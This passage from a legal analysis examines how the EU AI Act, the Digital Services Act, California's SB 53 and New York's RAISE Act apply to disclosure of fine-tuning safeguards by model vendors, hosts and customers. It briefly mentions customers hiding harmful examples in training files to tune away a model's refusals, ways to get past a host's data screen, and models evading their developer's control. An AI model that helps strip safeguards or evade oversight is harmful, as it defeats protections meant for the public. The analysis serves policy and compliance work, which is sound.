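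The hardest case is a model whose developer has kept it out of the EU. Under paragraphs 58 and 59, if a company builds such a model into an AI system and puts that system on the EU market, the model counts as on the EU market too. The developer is normally still the model's provider, but if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that built the system becomes the provider instead.

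These paragraphs concern integrating a model into a system, which a host doesn't do if it only offers the model for tuning over an API. Read literally, they would make the customer the provider if it built a tool on the tuned model and sold the tool in the EU. A host that also runs a chat page for the model has arguably built its own system, so the paragraphs would apply to it directly.

The Commission might extend the rule to other hosts, because it says it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act. That would stretch the definition of provider, which requires a company to have developed the model or had it developed. But the Commission already stretches that definition by applying it to a company that only built a system.

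Whichever company became the provider would find it very hard to comply, because it would have to describe the training of a model it did not train. The rule that lets a modifier document only its own changes probably wouldn't help, because the provider's duties would concern the original model. The open-source exemption probably wouldn't help either, because a licence that excludes the EU is not open to everyone. A host would be wise to check for such exclusions before offering a model to European customers.

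### Why a host is not a distributor of models

The AI Act's rules for distributors appear not to cover a host that passes on other companies' models. Article 3(7) defines a distributor as someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI *system* available on the EU market. The definition of "making available" in Article 3(10) covers both AI systems and general-purpose models, so lawmakers evidently could have included models in the distributor definition too. The definition of an importer also covers only systems.

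A host can be a distributor if it supplies a complete system, such as another company's recruitment assistant. But the distributor duties in Article 24 apply only to high-risk systems and mostly involve checking that the provider has supplied the right markings and documents. They do not require the distributor to describe any fine-tuning safeguards.

Before the AI Act was final, Gorwa and Veale (2023) discussed in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* whether sites like Hugging Face would count as distributors. They argued that these sites fall between the Act and the DSA. A model can contain illegal content, which is the DSA's usual subject, but it is also a tool that people can use for many purposes. Treating a marketplace as a distributor would require it to check what its users upload. That conflicts with the EU's rules for intermediaries, which generally shield them from liability for material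 they don't know about and rule out any general duty to monitor.

The final Act mostly avoids this conflict. It leaves models out of the definition of a distributor, and Article 2(5) preserves the DSA's liability rules. But this leaves part of the gap that Gorwa and Veale identified, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models define no separate role for a company that only supplies other people's models.

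### Written agreements with makers of high-risk systems

Article 25(4) is the only part of the AI Act that clearly covers companies that host fine-tuning. It applies to any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The third party and the system's provider must have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

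Recital 88 lists "model training, model retraining, model testing and evaluation" among the things suppliers contribute, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information*. A host that fine-tunes a model for a customer's CV-ranking tool is selling model retraining in the ordinary sense of the term.

Tools, services and components that a supplier makes publicly accessible under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A host that sells tuning as a paid service cannot use this exemption, even if every model in its catalogue is open-weight. A developer cannot use it for a general-purpose model either, as Recital 89 confirms. Open-source training software, such as a library that a host runs, can qualify.

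The article does not list what the agreement must contain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, proposes letting a supplier refuse any request that is not necessary for a specific duty of the customer. Schnurr says the supplier should at least provide relevant information that the customer cannot reasonably obtain itself. He also suggests that customers can ask for more about an input that strongly influences the system's risks.

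These principles favour the customer when applied to fine-tuning. Tuning can change how a system treats job applicants, so it can greatly affect risk. The customer can test the finished model, but it cannot see whether the host added safety examples during training, removed some of the customer's examples or ran its own tests. If the customer needs those facts for its data governance or robustness tests, the host should provide them. The host would have less reason to disclose how often it rejects other customers' files.

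The customer's documentation duties support such requests. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk system must document how it used or modified pre-trained systems and tools from third parties, how it cleaned its data and how it tested the system. A customer that knows nothing about the host's process will struggle to document all of this. National authorities can therefore learn about a host's safeguards from the customer's file, even though the host does not report to them.

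Schnurr distinguishes several ways of sharing information. The examples in the last column apply his categories to fine-tuning and are not his own:

| Way of sharing | What he would share this way | Possible example for a tuning host |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | General information that is not sensitive | Whether the host screens training files |
| Exchange between the two companies, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement | Performance results and test procedures | Safety scores for the customer's tuned model |
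| Disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party | Highly sensitive procedures and vulnerabilities | Known ways to get past the screen |

Article 25(4) doesn't require any particular one of these forms, or require the host to publish anything. Schnurr acknowledges that the article gives no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the customer. The contract could allow for a trusted third party, as long as that party's assurance ultimately reaches the customer.

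The Act does not make clear how well it protects trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention the written agreements in paragraph 4. Schnurr relies on recital 88, under which suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. A host could therefore probably keep its exact thresholds secret, but not withhold everything.

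### Hosts that do not know what the customer is building

Tuning is often self-service, so a host may not know that a customer's model will rank job applicants. The text of Article 25(4) has no exception for this. Schnurr would apply the provision only where the supplier has a direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system "concerning that system". He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed the service for such uses or knew of the use and accepted it.

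This would be a sensible limit for a search engine that someone else's AI agent happens to call. It is harder to justify for a tuning host, which sells the customer a change to the model the system depends on. If one line in standard terms were enough, many hosts would add it, and customers would lose their only clear right to information from the host under the AI Act. Microsoft, which hosts fine-tuning, was among the supporters of the CERRE project, along with Apple and Booking.com. CERRE attributes the paper's views to its author alone.

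Schnurr also argues that information should pass along existing contracts, so a customer would ask its host and the host would ask the model's developer. This works if the host has a commercial agreement with the developer, as Amazon presumably does with Anthropic. It may fail for an open-weight model that the host downloaded, because the host has only a licence and no contract that entitles it to information. The developer may also be exempt from preparing documentation for businesses. On its face, Article 25(4) covers that developer too, but the customer may have no practical way to get a written agreement.

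Enforcement against hosts is also uncertain. The Act's definition of an "operator" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only supply tools or services. Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for infringements by operators, so an authority probably could not fine a host under that article for refusing to sign an agreement. The customer's realistic alternative is to choose another host. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could give customers a standard list of questions about fine-tuning safeguards.

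### Does the Digital Services Act require a host to describe its data screen?

The DSA applies to intermediaries that serve users in the EU, including business users, wherever the intermediary is based. One category is hosting services, which store information that users provide, at those users' request. The recitals give cloud computing and file storage as examples.

A tuning customer uploads a training file and the host stores it, which fits the definition well. The host could object that it stores the file only to carry out the training, so the storage is incidental to a different service. That objection is stronger if the host deletes the file after the job than if it keeps the file for reuse. But the DSA can cover one part of a company's business without covering the rest, so the file storage can count as an intermediary service even if the training does not.

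The tuned model is a less certain case. The customer supplied the examples, but the host's machines produced the new weights, so the customer may not have "provided" them. A model that the customer tuned elsewhere and then uploaded would fit that term better.

If the host provides a hosting service under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 14 requires its terms and conditions to explain any restrictions on the information users provide, including the policies, procedures, measures and tools the company uses for content moderation. The terms must also cover automated decisions and human review, and be publicly available in plain language. The DSA's definition of content moderation includes detecting and dealing with user-provided material that is illegal or breaks the company's terms.

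A screen that finds hateful examples in a training file and stops the job does almost exactly that. On this reading, the file is stored information, the screen moderates it, and the terms must describe the screen. But the DSA was written mainly for material that people might see, and no one may ever read a private training file. A host could also argue that it is checking the inputs to its own product, not moderating content. The wording seems to favour disclosure, but neither side's argument is conclusive.

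Article 14 would reach the other fine-tuning safeguards less easily:

| Safeguard | Would the host's terms have to describe it? |
|---|---|
| Vetting of customers | Probably not, if it concerns who the customer is and not what the customer uploads |
| Screening of training files | Probably, if the file storage is a hosting service |
| Adding safety examples during training | No, because it does not restrict the customer's information |
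| Testing the tuned model | Uncertain, because the host's training produced the model |
| Monitoring later use | Uncertain, since prompts come from users but the host may not store them at their request |

Where Article 14 does apply, a general description of the screen would probably be enough, because the article does not expressly require disclosure of thresholds or results. A host that checks only whether a file has the right format would have no content moderation to describe, and Article 14 would not require it to start screening. Microsoft describes its screening in technical documentation, but Article 14 would require the relevant information in the terms themselves.

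Two other DSA provisions could reveal more. The first, Article 17, requires a hosting service to give a user specific reasons when it restricts the user's content or suspends the service because the content is illegal or breaks the terms. The reasons must mention any use of automated tools. If this covers a blocked tuning job, the host would have to tell the customer why a file failed, which the customer on OpenAI's forum complained of having to guess. But the article lists particular types of restriction, and refusing to train on a file does not fit neatly into any of them.

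Article 15 requires annual public reports on content moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. If data screening counts as content moderation, a host would have to publish these indicators for its automated screening tools, although neither the AI Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish them. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from this reporting, but not from Article 14. Gorwa and Veale also noted that smaller model marketplaces must follow the DSA's rules on terms. Their point concerns sites that share models with the public, so it only partly supports the argument about private tuning services.

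The same reasoning would apply to closed-model vendors, which also store customers' training files. If a regulator or court accepted this reasoning, the DSA would cover both kinds of company even if their models posed no systemic risk.

### One host, one open-weight model and one customer

Suppose an American host lets European customers fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. The model has no systemic risk, and its developer published the weights under a licence that qualifies for the open-source exemption. A Dutch software firm uploads 10 million tokens of CVs and hiring decisions, has the host fine-tune the model on them, and in January 2028 starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. The host knows what the tool is for and screens the file for harmful content.

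| Company | What it must disclose | To whom | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A summary of its own training content | The public | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) |
| Developer | Information the Dutch firm needs to comply, in principle, though the firm has no contract with it | The Dutch firm | AI Act, Article 25(4) |
| Host | Nothing as a model provider, because it is not one | Nobody | AI Act, Article 3(3) and the guidelines |
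| Host | Relevant information about the tuning, under a written agreement | The Dutch firm | AI Act, Article 25(4) |
| Host | A description of its data screen | The public | DSA, Article 14, by inference |
| Host | The screen's accuracy and possible error rate, unless the host is a micro or small enterprise | The public | DSA, Article 15, by inference |
| Dutch firm | Technical documentation, including its tuning data, tests and use of the host's tools | National authorities | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV |
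| Dutch firm | Instructions covering the tool's accuracy, limitations and known risks | Employers that use the tool | AI Act, Article 13 |

Before signing up, the firm should ask the host to state in the agreement whether it changes or adds to the training data, what safety tests it runs on the tuned model, and whether the firm will receive the results. If the firm were building a contract-drafting tool that was not high-risk, it could ask the same questions, but Article 25(4) would not require the host to answer them.

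## Does California's frontier AI law require disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards?

California's SB 53 does not specifically require any company to disclose fine-tuning safeguards, but it does require the largest developers to publish a general account of how they reduce catastrophic risks. If they let customers fine-tune one of their most powerful models, that account should cover the safeguards on fine-tuning, though a sentence or two could be enough. Companies that host models and customers who fine-tune them normally have no obligations under the law.

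The main documents SB 53 requires go to the public, whereas under the EU's rules most of the detail goes to the AI Office. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), uses the word "fine-tuning" only once, in a rule for counting compute. On the better reading of that rule, a customer does not become a regulated developer by fine-tuning a powerful model, though some summaries could give that impression.

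### Which models and developers the law covers

SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet that threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

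California's compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The vendor in the earlier example trained its closed model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to give it extra duties in the EU but only 40% of California's threshold. It would have no duties under California's law for that model, however many customers tuned it.

A company whose flagship model makes it a large frontier developer can still have no duty to describe the safeguards on a smaller model that it opens to tuning. Google, for example, offers tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's guide describes tuning the GPT-4.1 family. SB 53 covers those services only if the model being tuned took more than 10^26 operations to train, which outsiders can't check unless the companies publish the figures.

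SB 53 has no special rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so probably only a small distilled model's own training counts toward the law's compute threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act examined in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) expressly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

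The law's disclosure duties also concern only catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
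- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

As under the EU Code, most of the tuning safeguards that companies describe address other harms. The definition also leaves out some serious misuse. If a criminal tuned a model to help write malware and then directed the attack personally, the cyberattack category would not apply, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion, because the model would not have acted without human oversight. The EU Code does cover help with large-scale cyberattacks.

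SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A vendor could therefore argue that a fine-tuned model repeating only published chemistry poses no catastrophic risk, even if the original model would have refused to answer.

### Opening a model to tuning counts as deployment

"Deploying" a frontier model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A fine-tuning service makes a model available for modification, so a vendor that offers one is deploying the model. The definition doesn't require the customer to receive the weights, so it covers tuning through an API as well as downloads.

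The law makes an exception for giving someone access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This would cover outside testers whom a vendor hires to attack its tuning service before launch. It probably would not cover ordinary customers, though a vendor might argue that tuning is a kind of development. A law firm that tunes a model on its contracts, for example, wants a better drafting tool, and any benefit to the vendor's own model is incidental.

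SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from deployment, so a vendor assessing a frontier model has to consider what customers could do by fine-tuning it. This is the law's strongest link to fine-tuning safeguards, although it depends on combining two definitions.

### What the framework must describe

Every large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

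| Subject | Does it cover fine-tuning safeguards? |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practices | Only if the developer adopts a standard that deals with tuning |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Not directly, though it may show whether the developer tunes the model when testing it |
| Mitigations for catastrophic risks | By implication, if the safeguard reduces such a risk |
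| Review of mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | By implication, because opening a tuning service is deployment |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | By implication, if outsiders test the tuning service |
| Updates to the framework, and when a model is modified enough to need new disclosures | By implication, since the developer's criteria may deal with tuning |
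| Security of unreleased model weights | Doubtful |
| Response to critical safety incidents | By implication, for incidents that involve tuned models |
| Internal governance | No, except perhaps who approves a tuning service |
| Risks from the developer's internal use of its models | No |

A developer would most naturally describe data screening, testing of the tuned model or monitoring of its use in the entry on mitigations. But it can describe its approach without listing every measure. For example, it might write that it applies stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable and checks them before each deployment. That statement would apply to fine-tuning, but readers still would not know whether the developer screens customers' files.

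The requirement on review before deployment is harder to meet without addressing fine-tuning if the developer sells it as a service. The developer must have a way to decide whether its mitigations are adequate, and this has to cover the decision to open a fine-tuning service. A framework that considered only ordinary chat use would arguably be incomplete.

The entry on security is of limited use here because it seems to be about theft and tampering, which a vendor would normally handle through its security team. It concerns "unauthorized modification or transfer" of unreleased weights, and a closed model's weights arguably remain unreleased while the model is on sale. A customer who hides harmful examples in a training file, against the vendor's terms, arguably modifies the weights without authority, but the tuning job changes a copy or adds an adapter and leaves the original intact.

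The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the framework somewhat more broadly than the statute does. It says a developer must disclose its measures against catastrophic risk and how it evaluates their effectiveness, which a court could use to favour a fuller description. But it also notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage these risks.

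A developer is legally required to follow its own framework, so if it writes that it screens every fine-tuning file for weapons-related material, it has to do so. This makes a specific framework more valuable to readers, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording general.

### What the transparency report must contain

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It can include the information in a system card, the longer document that many developers already release with a model. Large developers have to provide more than the others:

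| Item | Who must publish it | Does it cover fine-tuning safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages and types of output | All frontier developers | No |
| Intended uses | All frontier developers | No, though it might mention tuning |
| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | All frontier developers | A ban on harmful tuning or a rule on who may tune, without how the developer enforces it |
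| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large frontier developers | By implication, if the assessment considered tuning |
| Summary of the results | Large frontier developers | By implication, if the developer tested attacks through tuning |
| Summary of how far third-party evaluators took part | Large frontier developers | By implication, if they tested the tuning service |
| Summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Large frontier developers | By implication, if the framework relies on a tuning safeguard |

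California's SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to summarise their risk assessments, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California’s SB 53*, suggests that every frontier developer must. A startup that trained a frontier model could therefore let others fine-tune it and publish only basic facts about the model and its terms of use.

The last item in the table is where a large developer would most likely describe a data screen. If the developer's framework calls for measures against misuse by customers, the screen is a step taken to fulfil the framework. The committee's analysis again goes further than the statute, listing evaluations of how well the mitigations work among the report's contents. The statute mentions the results of risk assessments but does not separately require results for each mitigation, so a developer could report that the remaining risk is low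 without giving the share of harmful files that its screen missed.

SB 53 does not require developers to give business customers any documents beyond those they publish. A firm that wants to tune a frontier model can read these but has no right to ask follow-up questions, a right that signatories of the EU Code grant. The working group whose report led to the bill had pointed out that information on risks and mitigations helps other companies in the supply chain decide how to modify or add safeguards.

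### When a modified model needs a new report

The statute does not define "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures, so it writes much of the test that it applies to itself. A smaller frontier developer has no framework and has to interpret the phrase on its own.

Suppose a large vendor trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, released it in March 2026 and plans to open it to fine-tuning in December. Whether it needs a new transparency report depends on what it does to the model first:

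| Event | New transparency report? |
|---|---|
| The vendor opens tuning without changing the weights | Probably not, because the model is neither new nor modified |
| The vendor retrains the model to make its refusals harder to remove, then opens tuning | Only if this is a substantial modification |
| A customer tunes the model on its own contracts | Probably not |
| The vendor adds a tuning policy to its framework | No, but if the change is material it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days |

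In the first row, opening the service is a deployment and creates a new way to misuse the model, but a new report is required only if the model is new or substantially modified. Customers have used this model since March, so it would be a strained reading to call it "new" because it is newly available for modification. The vendor still has to follow its framework, including whatever it wrote about reviewing mitigations before deployment, but the public might see no new document. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a change in how customers can access a model may be enough to require an updated Model Report.

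The customer's version in the third row is less clear. The vendor runs the tuning job and then makes the result available to the customer for use, which is literally deploying a modified frontier model. If the customer had tuned away the model's refusals, the modification might well be substantial. The statute does not specify who must make the modification.

Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked lawmakers to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They made the request in a joint letter that the committee quotes. The enacted text contains no such clause. This is only weak evidence for the literal reading, since the letter came in the last days of the session and lawmakers may have seen no need for the change.

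A separate report for every customised version would serve little purpose, because the vendor would have to give the release date, languages and intended uses of a model that only one firm can use. It makes more sense to expect one report on the vendor's model that covers customers' fine-tuning as a source of risk. A vendor could remove most of the doubt by explaining in its framework how it treats customers' versions.

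### What a developer may withhold

A frontier developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It could justify redacting the exact severity level at which a screen rejects a file, either as a trade secret or on public-safety grounds. It would be much harder to justify redacting the fact that it screens files, since OpenAI and Microsoft publish that voluntarily.

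A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require the developer to send that version to the state. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies.

These rules apply only to information that the developer included in the document. A developer that writes a general framework without mentioning its data screen has no redaction to justify. Allowing developers to describe an "approach" probably keeps more detail about tuning safeguards from the public than allowing them to redact does.

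The law prohibits a frontier developer from publishing materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule covers voluntary disclosures as well as the two required documents, which gives those disclosures some legal backing. For example, it would apply to a help page claiming that a vendor tests every tuned frontier model for weapons knowledge.

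Developers' reports to the state add little information about fine-tuning safeguards. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, but these summaries do not have to cover fine-tuning by customers. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. These include a death or injury caused by unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, which might cover a customer's harmful fine-tuning if it broke the vendor's terms.

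The report form only has to cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The EU Code would also require the vendor to explain the root cause, including any safeguard that failed.

### Does a tuning customer become a frontier developer?

The threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run and later material changes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A customer who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold therefore ends up with a frontier model. It is harder to determine whether the customer also becomes a frontier developer.

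Suppose a firm adds 10^19 operations to the vendor's model of 2 × 10^26. That is roughly what three passes over the contracts firm's file of 10 million tokens would take on the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The argument for treating the firm as a frontier developer goes like this:

1. The tuned model's total compute is just over 2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model.
2. The firm trained that model, because fine-tuning is a form of training.
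3. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original training run.
4. The firm therefore counts the vendor's compute as well as its own and passes the threshold.

The argument fails at the third step. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The specifications determine how much compute is enough, but "has used" refers to the person. The firm used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the required amount.

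The broad reading would also make that part of the definition almost redundant. If everyone who tuned a frontier model were credited with its original compute, the Legislature could have defined a frontier developer simply as anyone who trains a frontier model. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives each phrase a purpose.

The broad reading would also produce odd results. The $500 million revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain with that much revenue would become a large frontier developer if it tuned a frontier model on ten examples, and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In its findings, the Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and that those companies' models may require further legislation later.

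The instruction that courts construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes does not clearly support the broad reading, because those purposes include sparing smaller companies. The committee's September analysis also describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the level of compute that the threshold requires, and an ordinary fine-tuning customer has far less.

Commentators have mostly described the model rule without discussing what it means for customers. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer defines the threshold as cumulative compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The law firm HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) also notes that the threshold includes compute for fine-tuning, and adds that the law targets developers rather than deployers. Both correctly describe which models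 qualify but omit the words "the developer applies", which readers need to work out whose fine-tuning counts.

The two readings give different answers mainly when a company modifies somebody else's model:

| Case | Is the result a frontier model? | Frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | Frontier developer if the original compute counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer adds 10^19 operations to a vendor's model of 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
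| A developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25, then adds 3 × 10^25 itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company adds 3 × 10^25 to another company's model of 8 × 10^25 | Probably | No | Yes |
| A company adds 1.2 × 10^26 to another company's model of 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the second row shows, the counting rule stops a developer from avoiding frontier developer status by training a model to just below the threshold, releasing it and then training it further.

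The third row is the best argument for the broad reading. The total compute is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is probably a frontier model. On the narrower reading, though, neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish anything about the model. The EU's one-third rule would make the second company a provider, since it added more than a third of the original compute. California has no equivalent rule for heavy modification, and a court would struggle to close that gap without also covering the supermarket chain.

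### A vendor, a host and a customer

A closed-model vendor has the most to disclose, but only if the model it opens to fine-tuning is a frontier model. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments. These should cover fine-tuning at least in general terms. A smaller vendor must publish its restrictions on use but does not have to explain how it enforces them.

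A host that fine-tunes another company's open-weight frontier model deploys it under the statute's definition, because the host makes the model available to third parties for modification. But the duties apply to frontier developers, and a host that has not trained a frontier model is not one. As under the EU rules, running many small fine-tuning jobs would not make it one.

A host such as Amazon or Microsoft is also a frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model. It is more natural to read the law as requiring transparency reports only for the developer's own models, because the framework's rules refer to those models, including where they mention the same reports. The wording could be clearer, though. The rule on transparency reports refers to "a new frontier model" without adding that the model must be the developer's own. Read literally, it would require such a company to publish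 a report before offering someone else's new frontier model for tuning.

A frontier developer that releases an open-weight model must publish the required documents. SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and making a model available for "copying" counts as deploying it. The developer doesn't screen customers' fine-tuning files, so it can't describe that safeguard, but it should explain how it manages the risk that others will fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

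| Company | What SB 53 requires it to publish that could cover tuning safeguards |
|---|---|
| Large vendor that offers tuning of a frontier model | A general approach to mitigations, plus summaries of its risk assessments and other steps |
| Smaller vendor that offers tuning of a frontier model | Generally applicable restrictions on use |
| Vendor that offers tuning only of models below 10^26 operations | Nothing about those models |
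| Large developer of an open-weight frontier model | Its approach to the risk of tuning by others, but not the hosts' safeguards |
| Host that has trained no frontier model | Nothing |
| Tuning customer that adds 10^19 operations | Nothing, on the better reading |

### How the bill narrowed in 2025

SB 53 became a transparency bill fairly late. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, announced the amendments that added disclosure duties for the largest AI companies. A week later, the same Assembly committee described the expanded bill in an earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. That version would have revealed considerably more about fine-tuning safeguards than the one Governor Newsom signed:

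| July 2025 version | Enacted version | Effect on tuning safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's protocol covered its foundation models, and it had to explain how it excluded any | The framework covers only frontier models | Smaller models open to tuning dropped out |
| The protocol described mitigations and how the developer assessed them "in specific detail" | The framework describes how the developer "approaches" mitigations | A general sentence may be enough |
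| The report gave the results of any assessment of mitigations | The report summarises risk assessments, their results and other steps | A developer need not report how well its data screen performed |
| The developer explained how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | No such requirement | Readers learn less about whether to trust a test |
| Dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack | The model must carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight | Tuning a model to help human hackers mostly dropped out |
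| Any unauthorised modification of a foundation model's weights was a critical safety incident | It must involve a frontier model and result in death or injury | Harmful tuning caught in time no longer has to be reported |

The first change probably had the largest effect on tuning services. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above the compute threshold would have had to cover its smaller models too, or explain why they posed no material catastrophic risk. That explanation might have had to address what customers could do by tuning the smaller models.

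The committee had also proposed independent audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols. Before the September hearing, lawmakers removed the audits and the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers were covered. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

Overall, the changes reduced the detail required and the number of models covered, but some strengthened the bill. The July version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the enacted version lowered it to 50. The enacted version also requires frontier developers with lower revenue to publish basic reports, whereas the revenue threshold the committee proposed in July would have exempted them from the disclosure duties.

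### Proposals to change the law in 2026

The California Department of Technology is reviewing the definitions. It invited public comments until 1 June 2026 on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which restates the definitions as enacted. The department must recommend any updates to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the due dates but no filed report.

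The department can only recommend changes, but the criteria it must consider are directly relevant to customers who fine-tune a vendor's model. It must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test based on each company's own compute does well on all three criteria. A customer knows roughly how much fine-tuning it plans to do but often can't find out how much compute the vendor used. The department could recommend that the law explicitly say these customers are not frontier developers, and suggest a separate rule for very heavy modification.

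*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, treats two design choices as still open for California: which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be. More detailed frameworks could make a large difference for fine-tuning safeguards without any change to the definitions. For instance, California might issue guidance asking developers to explain how their mitigations hold up when customers can modify the model.

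Governor Newsom has started a separate review of the law's substance. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked for recommendations on having independent organisations verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. A verifier with access to the tuning service could check whether a data screen works as the developer claims. He also asked about widening the definition of a critical safety incident, with a focus on loss of control rather than harmful tuning.

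The resulting recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), call for state baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If "all AI companies" includes hosts, these could be the first Californian standards to cover hosts' safeguards, but they would need legislation to become binding.

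AB 1, the ASSURE Act, followed on 7 December 2026. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill by Mowshowitz (2026), it would rewrite SB 53, place outside evaluators inside frontier developers and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. The lower threshold would cover the earlier vendor's model of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and probably many of the smaller models that companies open to tuning. A customer who added 10^19 operations would still use only a millionth of the new threshold.

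California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). AB 1 therefore can't realistically take effect before January 2028 unless lawmakers pass it as an urgency measure, which takes a two-thirds vote.

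## Which other American laws reach fine-tuning services or their customers?

None of the other main American AI laws explicitly requires companies to disclose fine-tuning safeguards. New York's RAISE Act will require roughly the same general disclosures from frontier developers as California's SB 53. California's AB 2013 and Colorado's new law on automated decisions can cover customers of fine-tuning services, whom SB 53 does not cover. But AB 2013 concerns training data, and the Colorado law concerns tools that help make decisions such as hiring.

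The most specific wording is in the July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that has not passed. It would have required developers to publish a report when they opened a frontier model to fine-tuning.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to change it, and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law follows SB 53 closely in many respects, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, so it can apply to a vendor based elsewhere if New York firms use its model.

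The amendments changed which models the law covers. The original set two thresholds for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, and had the separate $5 million rule for distilled models. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

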